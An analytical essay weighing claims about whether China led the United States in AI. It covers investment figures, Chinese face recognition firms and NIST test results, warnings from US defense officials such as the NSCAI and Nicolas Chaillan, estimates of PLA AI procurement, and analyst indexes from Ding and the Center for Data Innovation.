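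### Why Chinese models came close with so little private funding

Private funding alone does not determine the quality of a country's models. In March 2026, Stanford HAI put the best Chinese model within 2.7% of the best American one, even though China had far less private investment in AI. Lee Shih Ta pointed out this contrast in *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*.

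Part of the explanation is that the private investment figures miss the companies that built some of China's best models. According to Our World in Data's *Private investment in AI by region* (2026), the figures cover outside investment in privately held companies and omit listed companies and all companies' internal spending. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, is listed. Its plan to invest $53 billion over three years comes to nearly $18 billion a year, more than all the private AI investment in China in 2025. DeepSeek relied on money from its founder's hedge fund. PitchBook lists a $700 million round for DeepSeek but dates it to August 2025, seven months after R1's release.

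The figures also leave out money that AI companies raise on the stock market. In January 2026 the model developers Zhipu and MiniMax and two Chinese chip designers raised a combined $2.4 billion in Hong Kong within eight days, according to Tng and George.

Comparisons of private investment leave out state money, the omission that analysts mention most often. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese government guidance funds, which invest for both profit and policy goals, put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Private investors put $131.8 billion into Chinese AI companies from 2013 to 2025, against $757.3 billion in the United States. Stanford HAI also counts $20.4 billion in American public contracts and grants for 2013 to 2024. Adding all this public money to each country's private total reduces the American advantage from 5.7 to one to about 2.5 to one.

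That calculation favors China because some of the state money predates 2013 and some may already be counted in the private figures. PitchBook counted more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025 that included government-linked investors. China also announced a state venture fund for AI and other technologies in March 2025, but its $138 billion is an announced amount, not money already spent.

Counting internal spending widens the gap again. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported about $91 billion of capital spending in 2025, roughly five times Alibaba's planned yearly average. China was therefore spending much less than the United States on any broad measure, though not 23 times less. Chinese developers still came close to American ones, partly because they could use published methods and distillation and did not have to pay for all the failed experiments behind a new technique.

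CB Insights' finding was right on its own definition of an AI startup, but readers who took it as a sign that China would soon lead in AI were wrong about the best models. In October 2019 ABI Research, relying largely on the fall in investment, wrote that American restrictions seemed to have halted AI progress in China for the time being. That inference was also wrong, since Chinese researchers kept publishing more of the world's most-cited AI papers and DeepSeek released R1 a little over five years later.

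Funding is a better measure of what a country's companies can afford than of how capable their AI is. American companies have used their money to buy most of the world's AI compute, and they still had the best models in 2026. But the size of the funding gap was a poor guide to the size of the capability gap. The American lead in private investment roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025, the year DeepSeek's R1 convinced many commentators that China had caught up.

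## 2017–2022: face recognition companies as evidence of Chinese leadership

In the late 2010s, people who believed China was ahead in AI often pointed to four companies that sold face recognition: SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and CloudWalk. The research firm EqualOcean called them the "Chinese Computer Vision Dragons". Their customers included police forces, city governments, banks and phone makers. In 2018 investors valued SenseTime at $4.5 billion, more than any other AI startup in the world, according to SecureWorld. Kai-Fu Lee, who forecast a large Chinese lead in perception AI, invested early in Megvii through his firm.

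The companies also won international contests. In 2016 a team from SenseTime and the Chinese University of Hong Kong came first in object detection at ImageNet, then the best-known contest in computer vision. Megvii won the object detection event at the COCO contest in 2017. Both events required software to find and label many kinds of everyday objects in photographs, so the victories were evidence of skill in computer vision generally. But people most often cited the results of the US government's face recognition tests.

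### What the American tests measured

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs two main kinds of face recognition test. In verification, the software decides whether two photos show the same person, as a phone does when it unlocks. In identification, it searches for one face among thousands or millions. Developers submit finished software, and NIST runs it on photos the developers have never seen. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) compared 127 identification programs. Its main collection held 26.6 million photos, mostly police mugshots, of 12.3 million people.

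NIST scores identification in two ways. The investigation score is for uses where someone, such as a detective, can look through a list of possible matches. It is the share of searches in which the right person is not at the top of the list. The other score is for systems that check thousands of people a day and should raise an alarm only when a match is fairly likely to be correct. NIST sets the threshold for a match high enough that only one in 1,000 searches for someone outside the database produces a false alarm, then measures how often the software misses people who are in the database.

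The table shows miss rates for three developers searching among 12 million people, from NIST (2019).

| Developer | Investigation, June 2018 | Investigation, October 2018 | Strict setting, June 2018 | Strict setting, October 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (US) | 0.45% | 0.52% | 15.8% | 15.6% |
| NEC (Japan) | 3.20% | 0.31% | 20.0% | 5.8% |
| Yitu (China) | 0.55% | 0.55% | 12.4% | 11.1% |

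Yitu was close to the best in investigation and beat Microsoft on the strict setting. In June, a state research institute in Shenzhen did even better on that setting, with 10.7%, but four months later NEC had overtaken all of them.

Megvii did worse than Microsoft and Yitu in these tests. When the two photos of a person were taken about two years apart, its software missed 0.94% of people, compared with 0.32% for Microsoft and 0.66% for Yitu. When the photos were 18 years apart, Megvii missed 11.1%, Microsoft 1.6% and Yitu 3.3%.

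Other rankings favored China more. In November 2018, the month Grother and colleagues published their results, Chinese entries held the top five places on a NIST leaderboard, according to TechNode's *全球权威人脸识别竞赛成绩公布,中国人工智能算法继续领跑世界* (2018). Yitu took the first two, SenseTime the next two, and Megvii came eighth. The article's headline ends with the claim that Chinese AI algorithms "continue to lead the world", but the ranking covered only face recognition.

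In 2017, NIST helped run a face recognition contest for US intelligence agencies, in which 16 developers entered 41 programs, according to NIST's *Face Recognition Prize Challenge 2017*. Yitu won the prize for identification accuracy. The Russian company NtechLab won the other two prizes, for identification speed and verification accuracy, according to Biometric Update's *Ntechlab wins two categories at Face Recognition Prize Challenge*.

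China's strength soon extended well beyond the four companies. Seven of the top ten developers in NIST's August 2020 verification ranking were Chinese, counting the Beijing subsidiary of the Japanese company Canon, and none of the four companies was in the top five (Biometric Update, *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report*). In February 2023, CloudWalk and SenseTime still led several identification categories, while NEC and the French company Idemia led others (Biometric Update, *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*). By August 2026, Idemia was claiming first place in most identification categories (SecurityWorldMarket, *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results*, 2026).

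The claim that Chinese companies were among the best in the world at face recognition was therefore right, and in 2020 China had more developers near the top than any other country. The tests cannot show that China had the best technology overall, because entry is voluntary. Grother and colleagues note that a number of companies with face recognition products did not take part, and Amazon was one of them.

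They also attribute the large gains in accuracy since 2013 to convolutional neural networks, a form of deep learning that researchers around the world had described in published papers. At least 28 developers had beaten the best result from 2013. A top score was therefore stronger evidence of good engineering and training data than of a secret method.

### Police contracts as a source of data

Face recognition software improves with video of the same people from many angles, and China's police had far more of it than any company could collect. A company that ran a city's system could train its software on the city's footage. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) describes an August 2018 contract with a police department in Heilongjiang province for a system that could store and analyze at least 30 million face images. A company with such a contract could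 then use the improved software in commercial products, such as a system that follows shoppers around a store.

The economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied whether police work helped companies develop commercial products or slowed that development by keeping their engineers busy. They identified 7,837 Chinese face recognition firms and 28,023 contracts that public security agencies had awarded to them between 2013 and 2019. Because Chinese firms have to register new software with the government, the economists could also count each firm's releases. They trained a program to sort the releases into commercial and government products by their descriptions.

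They could not see how much data each firm received, so they counted the high-resolution cameras per resident that local authorities had already bought. They classed contracts in areas above the median as data-rich and the rest as data-scarce. They then checked whether firms' releases rose more after a first police contract when that contract was data-rich. Every firm in this comparison had won a police contract, so the money and prestige that come with any such contract could not explain a difference between the groups.

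Over three years, firms with data-rich contracts released about 1.9 more commercial products than firms with data-scarce ones, an increase of 20.2% on the pre-contract level. They also released 2.9 more government products, an increase of 51.9%. In Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes' AI Innovation Advantage* (2022), Yang attributes this to the fact that one algorithm can serve both kinds of customer, so a company does not have to choose between them.

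This is good evidence that police data helped. The two groups did not differ in output before the contracts, and the result held when the economists left out Beijing and Shanghai, left out contracts in a firm's home province, or adjusted for the value of the contract and the wealth of the area. But their sorting program identified a product's intended customer correctly only 72% of the time, and the number of releases is a poor measure of their quality.

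Even firms with data-scarce contracts released about 5.8 more commercial products over the same three years, three times the additional number linked to richer data. Some of that growth would probably have happened without any contract.

The research compares Chinese firms with one another, so it cannot show how much police data contributed to China's position relative to other countries. Beraja and colleagues suggest that the data helped Chinese firms become world leaders in face recognition. They also ask whether surveillance states might have an advantage in AI more generally, but do not claim to know.

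### Blacklisting, losses and late listings

On October 9, 2019, the US Commerce Department added 28 Chinese organizations to its Entity List. Suppliers now needed a license to send them anything covered by US export rules, and officials would normally refuse one for most items. Twenty of the organizations were police bodies in the Xinjiang region, and the other eight were companies, including SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) links the organizations to mass detention and high-tech surveillance of Uighurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. The department added CloudWalk in 2020.

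The listing made it harder for the companies to buy American technology and attract foreign investors, but it did not stop Chinese police forces from buying their products. The first signs of financial trouble had appeared before the listing. Megvii had applied in August 2019 to sell shares in Hong Kong, and its prospectus showed a loss of 5.2 billion yuan in six months on revenue of about 950 million. That figure exaggerates the problem, because most of the loss came from an accounting rule that treats a rise in the value of investors' preferred shares as a cost to the company.

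Megvii never completed the listing. Its co-founder Yin Qi said in July 2020 that the company was suspending its plans because it had enough cash, EqualOcean reported. Megvii later applied to list in Shanghai but withdrew the application in 2024. Yitu had withdrawn its Shanghai application in 2021. SenseTime postponed its Hong Kong listing in December 2021 when the US Treasury barred Americans from investing in it, but listed later that month. CloudWalk listed in Shanghai in May 2022.

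SenseTime kept losing money after it went public. It lost 2.48 billion yuan in the first half of 2024, more than its revenue, and 1.49 billion in the first half of 2025, according to its *Interim Results Announcement* (2025). In the first half of 2026 it reported a profit of 617 million yuan, its first since listing. The Standard's *China's SenseTime posts first profit of 617 million yuan since listing* (2026) attributed this partly to the rising value of its stakes in other AI companies. According to SenseTime's *Interim Results Announcement* (2026), its operating profit of 945 million yuan included 2.1 billion of "other gains", mostly from investments and the disposal of subsidiaries. Without those gains, it would have had an operating loss of about 1.2 billion.

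SenseTime's main business has shifted from face recognition to generative AI. In the first half of 2026, generative AI, including cloud services, brought in 80% of its revenue, and computer vision brought in 17%. The company cut jobs as it reorganized around the new business, and its research spending fell 17% in a year, mainly because of lower staff costs. It still describes itself as the largest company in China's computer vision market, for the tenth year in a row. But its computer vision revenue was just 497 million yuan (roughly $75 million) in those six months, so that market is quite small.

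The other three have also moved toward language models. CloudWalk and Yitu have built their own, but neither is among China's leading developers. Yin Qi still chairs Megvii and in January 2026 also became chairman of StepFun, a Shanghai company that develops large language models, according to Tech Buzz China's *YIN Qi (印奇)* (2026).

### From faces to language models

China did lead in surveillance uses of AI. No other country's police bought face recognition on a comparable scale, and the Chinese companies that supplied the technology could match or beat most foreign rivals in independent tests. But it was a mistake to infer from this that China led, or would soon lead, in AI as a whole.

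Skill at face recognition was a poor guide to who would build the best language models, in China or elsewhere. Russia's NtechLab won two of the three prizes in 2017, and Japan's NEC had the most accurate identification software by many measures in late 2018, but neither country went on to lead in general-purpose AI. Microsoft was the strongest American company in the 2018 results but later relied on OpenAI for its most capable language models.

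Some of the four companies' strengths did carry over, above all their people. Yan Junjie, a former SenseTime vice-president, founded the model developer MiniMax. Two of the four researchers who wrote the 2015 paper on residual networks had moved from Microsoft to Megvii, and one of them, Zhang Xiangyu, later became StepFun's chief scientist. Engineers who had trained large vision systems knew how to prepare data and run many chips at once. Their knowledge of images also became more useful once developers wanted language models to understand pictures.

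SenseTime's data centers also remained useful after the shift to language models. By August 2026 the company operated a large amount of compute, some of it with Chinese chips, and was providing services to four other developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can build on). The data centers may have been worth more in this period than the face recognition software.

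The collections of faces and the software trained on them were of little use for language. The software was also tiny compared with a frontier language model. NIST could run it on one core of an ordinary server processor, without AI chips, and it processed a photo in less than a second. A frontier language model needs several AI chips to answer a question and thousands to train. A company could therefore be excellent at face recognition without having run a project on that many chips.

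The face recognition business also didn't produce the money for a foundation model. A city that buys a surveillance system also pays for servers, other equipment and installation, and much of that money goes to other suppliers. Even in the first half of 2025, after SenseTime's turn to generative AI, hardware and subcontractors made up 86% of its cost of sales. In July 2025, Yin challenged the founders of foundation model companies to justify spending 2 to 3 billion yuan a year on compute, as zhangxinyue (2025) reported for TMTPost. That would have taken about half of SenseTime's revenue when it was already losing money.

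The companies that became China's leading model developers had other sources of money, or started with language. Alibaba and ByteDance could pay for compute from their existing businesses. DeepSeek had backing from its founder's hedge fund, which had bought thousands of Nvidia chips before the broad US export controls. Tsinghua University researchers who had worked on language started Zhipu and Moonshot AI, which could spend investors' money on language models without maintaining camera systems for hundreds of cities.

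## 2019–2021: warnings from US defense and security officials

Between 2019 and 2021, many of the best-known warnings about Chinese AI came from people who worked for the US military or advised it. Most of them thought the United States was still ahead but that China could pass it within about ten years. But Nicolas Chaillan, the Air Force's first chief software officer, described the contest as all but lost after he resigned in 2021. News coverage sometimes made the milder warnings sound as severe as his.

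### Before the commission's report

Mark Esper, defense secretary from July 2019 to November 2020, called AI his top priority and said that the winner of the AI competition would have a battlefield advantage for decades. Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, recalled these remarks at a press conference in April 2021, according to Rev's *Pentagon Briefing Transcript on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Esper was describing the stakes and did not claim in these remarks that China was ahead.

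In January 2020, the researchers Imbrie, Kania and Laskai wrote in *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* that there was no easy answer to which country was leading in AI, or even to how to measure it.

In August 2020, the political scientist Graham Allison, of Harvard's Belfer Center, and Eric Schmidt warned in *Is China Beating the US to AI Supremacy?* (Allison and Schmidt 2020) that China might overtake the United States in applying AI during the next decade. They also gave reasons to believe that the United States could win.

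Allison published a version under his own name in The National Interest, titled *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?* He argued that China would have the advantage over the coming decade if companies mostly put existing methods to use, because it had more data and more people to clean it, but that the United States would have the advantage if the biggest advances came from breakthroughs like deep learning. Kai-Fu Lee had made nearly the same argument in 2018. Large language models were a breakthrough, and American companies led in them, which is consistent with both arguments.

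Allison's reasoning was therefore right about who would benefit from a breakthrough. The warning about applying AI covers the years to 2030, so it cannot be fully judged yet. The evidence so far is mixed. China installs far more factory robots, but American companies earn far more from selling access to their AI models.

Schmidt, who by then chaired a national commission on AI, repeated the warning at a conference in October 2020. Heath (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Cold War on the horizon*, described the United States as leading "for now" and reported Schmidt's call for a national strategy of doing "whatever it takes". Schmidt was also among the outside reviewers whom Allison, Klyman and colleagues (2021) thanked in *The Great Tech Rivalry*, a Belfer Center paper comparing the two countries, though he was not responsible for its conclusions. The essay, the commission's report and the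 Belfer paper are therefore not fully independent judgments, because he had a part in all three.

### The commission's "next decade"

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018. Schmidt chaired it and Work was vice chair, and the 15 members included executives from Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon. The commission approved a 750-page report on March 1, 2021, after two years of work, according to Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021).

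In its most quoted sentence, NSCAI's *Final Report* said that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to surpass the United States as the world's AI leader in the next decade "if current trends do not change". The report also said that the US armed forces could lose their technical advantage within the next decade if they did not adopt AI faster.

Schmidt and Work made the clearest statement about China's position at the time in their preface, *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, which called China "an AI peer in many areas and an AI leader in some applications". The face recognition tests show that they were right about some applications, but "many areas" is too vague to check.

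At the April press conference, Work explained that the ten-year figure came from China's stated goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. He took this to mean that Chinese leaders thought they needed another eight to ten years. His timing therefore rested at least partly on China's 2017 plan, which was also the source of the dates Schmidt had quoted that year. Although the plan is good evidence of what China wanted, it is weak evidence of when China would succeed.

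The forecast is not due until March 2031. At the halfway point, in March 2026, the best American model was still slightly ahead of the best Chinese one in Stanford HAI's comparison. The forecast will also be hard to refute because it depended on current trends continuing, and those trends changed, partly as the commissioners had recommended. They had asked for export controls on chipmaking equipment, coordinated with allies, and the United States introduced broad controls in October 2022. Private investors then put far more into American AI companies than anyone had in 2021. If China still trails in 2031, the commissioners can reasonably say that the United States did not follow the course they had warned about.

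The forecast about military advantage has the same due date and condition. It may still be untestable then, because the commissioners did not say how to measure the advantage.

Both men sometimes put the warning more strongly. Work told a House hearing in March 2021 that China would overtake the United States technologically in the next decade if the Pentagon did not take the steps he proposed, according to USNI News' *Panel* (2021). In November 2024 Schmidt said at Harvard that the United States was falling behind China in the race to develop more powerful AI, which The Harvard Crimson (2024) described as a shift from his earlier position. He was right if he meant that the American lead was shrinking, and DeepSeek released R1 two months later. But China had not moved ahead of the United States in the best released models.

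### Work's scorecard

At the April press conference, Work said that China was "a little bit ahead" in putting AI applications into wide use. An ABC News reporter then asked a question that took Work to have said China was "way ahead". Work corrected him and said the commission did not believe China was ahead in AI. He then went through the six layers of what the commissioners called the AI stack.

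| Layer | Ahead in 2021, according to Work | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Talent | United States | It attracts the best people from around the world |
| Hardware | United States and its allies | They have the advantage in chips |
| Algorithms | United States | China could catch up in five to ten years |
| Data | China | It has a lot of data and fewer privacy restrictions |
| Applications | China | It is very good at putting them into use |
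| Integration | China | It has a coherent strategy for combining the other layers |

Work concluded that the United States was ahead overall because he considered talent, hardware and algorithms more important than the other three areas. The headline of Breaking Defense's 2021 article, *China Leads US In 3 Of 6 AI Areas*, was accurate but omitted the other three areas and the overall result. The article itself began with the narrow American lead.

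Work's overall judgment was right, largely for the right reasons. When language models took off, researchers and compute mattered most, and American companies had more of both. His judgment on hardware has the most support, though Breaking Defense noted that China would gain the advantage if it took control of Taiwan and its chip factories.

China did have an advantage in data but, as with Lee's forecast, it helped little with language models. The claim about integration is the weakest, since having a strategy is different from carrying it out. The estimate of five to ten years for algorithms reached its five-year mark in April 2026, when Chinese developers were close to American ones but still behind.

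Another reporter asked about Schmidt's estimate that China was perhaps two years behind. Lieutenant General Michael Groen, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, replied that such an advantage was very difficult to measure. He praised American universities and small companies but gave no number. The two-year estimate can't be tested without a way to measure the gap.

### Chaillan's claim that it was "already over"

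Chaillan announced his resignation on LinkedIn in early September 2021. He complained that the Pentagon put officers with no computing experience in charge of computing projects and wasted the time of people it had hired from industry. He wrote that he and the Air Force department's chief information officer had been left "largely unempowered", according to Overt Defense's *Former Air Force Chief Software Officer* (2021).

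In October he told the Financial Times that the United States would be unable to compete with China within 15 to 20 years. In his opinion, the contest was already over and the outcome was "a done deal." News organizations around the world reported the interview. A story in Insurance Journal (2021) began by stating that China had won the AI battle, and DW ran the headline *US has lost AI race with China, ex-Pentagon chief says* (2021).

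Chaillan blamed Google's reluctance to work with the military and long American debates about the ethics of AI, Verdict reported. He also said that cyber defenses in some government departments were at "kindergarten level". These are reasons to think the American government was slow, but they don't measure what the Chinese military had built or how well it worked. The Insurance Journal story also cited Western intelligence assessments, but those were forecasts that China would probably dominate AI and several other technologies within a decade or so.

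Chaillan soon objected to the coverage. He wrote on LinkedIn that he had "never said we lost", only that the United States would have no chance of winning in 15 years if it did not wake up. This is hard to reconcile with his remark that it was already over. In the same post he said that China was leading in AI and cyber "NOW", not in ten years' time. The commission had rejected that claim six months earlier.

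Officials disagreed with him, some more firmly than others:

- John Kirby, the Pentagon's spokesman, said that Chaillan was entitled to his views and that the department knew it had a lot of work to do, according to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon not conceding AI and cyber dominance to China*.
- Raj Iyer, the Army's chief information officer, called the claim "absolutely not true" and pointed to the Pentagon's close work with industry, Breaking Defense (2021) reported.
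- Groen said that no one could match the US military in using AI for tactical decisions, according to Defense One's *Pentagon AI Chief Responds to USAF Software Leader Who Quit in Frustration* (2021). He accepted that China had far more data on its own citizens but denied that this gave it an advantage on the battlefield.

Iyer and Groen offered no more public measurements than Chaillan did. Close work with industry is a reason to expect good technology, but Groen's boast is as hard to test as the claim he was answering. Jim Waldo, a computer scientist at Harvard, gave a more useful reply in The Washington Times (2021). He pointed out that much American innovation came from private companies and found the idea of the military leading AI research "laughable". The Pentagon's slowness was therefore poor evidence about the country as a whole. Waldo still thought that the armed forces should use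 more AI and that the United States could lose if it did not invest.

Chaillan's critics largely agreed with him that the Pentagon was too slow. Groen said the department's culture had to change, and Schmidt and Work had written in March that the government was "a long way from being 'AI-ready'". The Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, invited Chaillan to discuss his recommendations, and Chaillan said he had agreed to advise him without pay. Chaillan may have had something to gain from the alarm, since his LinkedIn profile listed him as founder of a cybersecurity startup that sold to federal agencies, but others had made the same complaint.

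The complaint was sound, but it did not show that China was ahead. Chaillan's claim that China led in AI in 2021 was wrong for the most capable models, since American companies were well ahead in language models when ChatGPT came out a year later. Most of his evidence concerned military AI, where the claim cannot be tested with public information. His forecast was for 2036 at the earliest.

### What the Chinese military was buying

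The best public evidence of the time was *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), published in the same month as Chaillan's interview. The three researchers, who worked at the Georgetown research center CSET, studied purchases by China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and by state-owned defense companies.

The researchers started with 66,207 procurement records published between late March and the beginning of December 2020. These included 18,354 public notices of equipment contracts, for everything from toilet seats to combat drones. The researchers searched the contract names for 14 keywords, such as "intelligent", "unmanned" and "algorithm", and found 523 matches. They read these and removed 180 that had no clear connection to AI, such as contracts for automatic drilling equipment. The remaining 343 made up 1.9% of the public contracts.

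Of the 343 contracts, 121 were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles, mostly aircraft. Another 63 were for intelligence and surveillance, 38 for maintenance and logistics, and 29 for information and electronic warfare. The buyers called nearly all the vehicles "intelligent", but the researchers could not tell what that meant or whether machine learning was involved. Sorting the contracts by use was also partly guesswork. When the researchers had an AI assistant repeat the sorting, its labels matched theirs only 62% of the time, even after they had revised some of their own.

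The contracts were small. Only 205 had published prices, which averaged $240,000 and totaled $49 million. The largest, at $3 million, was for a system to manage drone data. The researchers thought the most expensive AI projects were probably secret, and about a quarter of all the records they collected were classified as confidential or secret.

They estimated total spending by assuming that public contracts reflected the PLA's priorities. China spent roughly $86 billion a year on military equipment, and 1.9% of that is $1.6 billion. They compared this figure and an earlier upper estimate with analyses of the Pentagon's budget.

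| Country | What the estimate covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| China | AI-related equipment, including drones, 2020 | More than $1.6 billion |
| China | Defense-related AI research, 2018 | At most $2.7 billion |
| United States | AI purchases and research, 2020 | $0.8–1.3 billion |
| United States | Unmanned and autonomous systems, 2020 | A further $1.7–3.5 billion |

CSET summarized the result as Chinese spending "roughly equivalent to that of the U.S. military". That is reasonable as an order of magnitude, but which country spent more depends on whether unmanned systems count as AI. China is ahead if the American total leaves them out. Since the Chinese contracts included drones, it is fairer to include them on both sides, which raises the American total to between $2.5 billion and $4.8 billion and puts the United States ahead. Also, one of the two Chinese figures covers equipment, while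 the other covers research.

Actual spending could be lower than the $1.6 billion that the researchers describe as a floor. Their method assumes that AI's share of the number of contracts equals its share of the money, which is true only if AI contracts are as large as the others on average. Ships and fighter aircraft cost far more than $240,000, so the method could overstate AI spending. Secret projects and research could make the true figure higher. Even the upper estimates for both countries are well below the $8 billion a year that Work's commission wanted the Pentagon to spend on AI research and development.

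Other findings cast doubt on the idea that the PLA was already ahead. Fedasiuk and colleagues found that it saw the US military as both a "strong enemy" and a role model for AI development. The PLA depended on AI chips designed by American companies and made in Taiwan and South Korea. For example, one unit ordered a foreign-language text-processing system from a Nanjing company whose products relied on Nvidia processors. American rules did little to keep such chips from the PLA at the time, since only 8% of the 273 suppliers were on US export control or sanctions lists.

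The PLA also struggled to get data for certain weapons, such as the radar signatures that help software recognize a target, partly because it had little operational experience. This supports Groen's point that records on Chinese citizens are of limited use in a war. According to an earlier CSET study, Chinese military experts expected AI to improve surveillance and strikes but feared that relying on it would leave their systems open to deception and cyberattack.

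The researchers still called the PLA's progress in buying AI "extraordinary". Most of its AI suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010, so it had bypassed the slow state-owned firms that many analysts expected to hold it back. The researchers expected the PLA to use AI against American information systems and submarines over the next five to ten years, but they left open how this would affect the military balance.

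### Military AI since 2021

China's military has continued to buy AI on a larger scale. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024, or about 119 a month, compared with about 43 a month in the 2020 sample. Some of the increase may come from differences in how the two teams collected and classified contracts, so the figures are only a rough sign of growth.

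The Pentagon has also been buying much more AI. Its commitments under AI contracts rose from $190 million in the period up to August 2022 to $557 million in the period up to August 2023, according to TIME. The maximum that all federal agencies might pay under such contracts rose from $355 million to $4.6 billion, almost entirely because of the Pentagon. Brookings (2026) found that federal AI contracts kept growing strongly up to March 2026 and that more of the work went to larger companies. The department sped up its buying, as the commission and Chaillan had urged, but contract values don't measure whether soldiers got useful systems.

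These American figures are not comparable with the Chinese estimate. The $557 million for 2023 is less than the lowest estimate of Pentagon AI spending in 2020 because it covers contracts identified as AI, while the 2020 estimate covers whole budget programs. The PLA's estimated $1.6 billion is almost three times the $557 million, but most of that difference could come from how the spending was counted.

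Recent evidence still points clearly to an American advantage only in chips. In April 2026, as Congress considered tighter export controls, McFaul and Bresnick used PLA procurement documents to argue in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that China's military would benefit from advanced American chips. But better chips do not show that the US military has better AI in the field. No one runs a public test like NIST's for the two countries' drones, targeting software or cyber weapons, so outsiders cannot test claims that either military leads in AI.

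## 2018–2022: analysts who said China's AI strength was overstated

Between 2018 and 2022, several researchers argued that Kai-Fu Lee, Eric Schmidt and others had overrated China's AI strength. They compared the resources each country had for building AI and found that the United States had more chips, money and top researchers. China's clearest advantage was data, which they thought was less valuable than many people assumed.

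### Ding's index

Jeffrey Ding, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote one of the first detailed rebuttals. Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, called it a myth that China was winning an AI arms race. To check the claim, he built the AI Potential Index, which estimates each country's share of the world's total AI capability.

Ding started with four "drivers" of AI development: hardware, data, research and the commercial AI sector. For each, he chose one to three countable measures and found each country's share of the world total. He averaged the shares within each driver, then averaged the four results, giving them equal weight.

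| Driver | What Ding counted | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production; funding for makers of reprogrammable chips | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research | AI experts; presentations at a leading AI conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial sector | AI companies; investment in 2012–16; startup funding in 2017 | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| Overall score | Average of the four drivers | 17 | 33 |

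Ding concluded that China had about half of America's AI capability. He also tested the argument of Qi Lu, chief operating officer of the Chinese search company Baidu, that China's lead in data would outweigh its weaknesses. Ding calculated that data would have to count more than four times as much as each of the other drivers for China to match the United States, but his figures give a threshold slightly above five.

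Ding described the index as a first estimate, and some of his measures were poor. He could not find a figure for America's share of the world's data, so he counted phone users instead. For startup funding, he used CB Insights' count for 2017, the one year in which China led. Without that figure, China's score falls from 17 to 14. His hardware measures also left out graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips developers mostly use to train AI, although he noted that China depended on foreign companies for them. A better index would probably have shown a larger American lead.

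Ding was right that China was not ahead in 2018. China's score on his index, about half that of the United States, is harder to interpret because the index mostly measures resources. A country with half the resources could be a few months or many years behind.

### The Center for Data Innovation's scores

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank in Washington, made a larger comparison that included the European Union. The first edition gave the United States 44.2 points out of 100, China 32.3 and the EU 23.5, according to ITIF (2019), an affiliated think tank. The second edition, *Who Is Winning the AI Race* (Castro and McLaughlin, 2021), gave the United States 44.6 points, China 32.0 and the EU 23.3.

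The center's analysts used about 30 metrics, each worth one to five points. They usually divided a metric's points among China, the United States and the EU in proportion to their totals. For example, China had 214 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, the United States had 113 and the EU had 91, so China received 51% of the points for that metric.

The table shows the 2021 scores. The combined figures for talent and adoption are calculated from the totals.

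| Category | Points available | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies and their funding | 25 | 4.1 | 15.5 |
| Data | 25 | 11.6 | 8.0 |
| Research | 15 | 4.1 | 7.2 |
| Hardware | 10 | 2.3 | 6.3 |
| Talent and adoption | 25 | 9.9 | 7.6 |
| Total | 100 | 32.0 | 44.6 |

The size of the American lead depends heavily on the weight given to each category. Castro and McLaughlin gave data two and a half times as many points as hardware, but they measured data partly by broadband subscriptions and mobile payments, which are a poor guide to whether a country can train a language model. Swapping the weights of data and hardware would increase the lead from under 13 points to about 21.

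Between the two editions, China gained on the United States or extended its own lead in more than half of the updated metrics. The overall American lead still grew slightly, partly because venture funding was weighted heavily and Chinese startups raised far less than American ones in 2019. Castro and McLaughlin recognized that China's progress did not show in the total. They expected China to close the gap eventually unless the United States adopted a more active AI strategy. Their forecast was a better guide to the next five years than the scores, but "eventually" is too vague to test.

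Adjusting the scores for the size of each country's workforce raised the American score to 58.0 and lowered China's to 17.8. This adjustment is misleading for frontier models, because a few well-funded companies can build them regardless of how many workers the country has.

### Whether consumer data was an advantage

Both comparisons put China ahead in data. Matt Sheehan, a researcher at MacroPolo, argued that a single ranking was too simple. His *Much Ado About Data* (2019) compared the two countries on five aspects of data.

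China led in the depth of its data, because its apps recorded more of what people did offline, and in access to data from public places, such as street camera footage. The United States led in quality, because its records were more accurate and better organized, and in diversity, because its companies had users all over the world. A face recognition program trained on a billion Chinese faces might struggle in Ethiopia or Norway. Neither country clearly led in quantity. Chinese companies could grow faster at home, but Facebook had 2.3 billion users and WeChat, China's main messaging app, had 1.1 billion.

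Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, two Oxford researchers, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020 that data collected for one purpose is rarely useful for another, so China's surveillance records would not help it discover drugs or build self-driving cars.

The analysts were right about language models, where China's consumer data helped little. America's supposed advantages in consumer data were not decisive either. OpenAI had no popular consumer app when it trained its early language models, yet it overtook Google and Facebook. Their argument is weaker for face recognition, where police footage helped Chinese companies.

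Sheehan also warned that new methods could make user data less important and make chips and researchers more important. His example was AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo that produced its own training data by playing against itself. Language models later had the effect Sheehan described, but they did so by learning from public text.

### Where the top researchers worked

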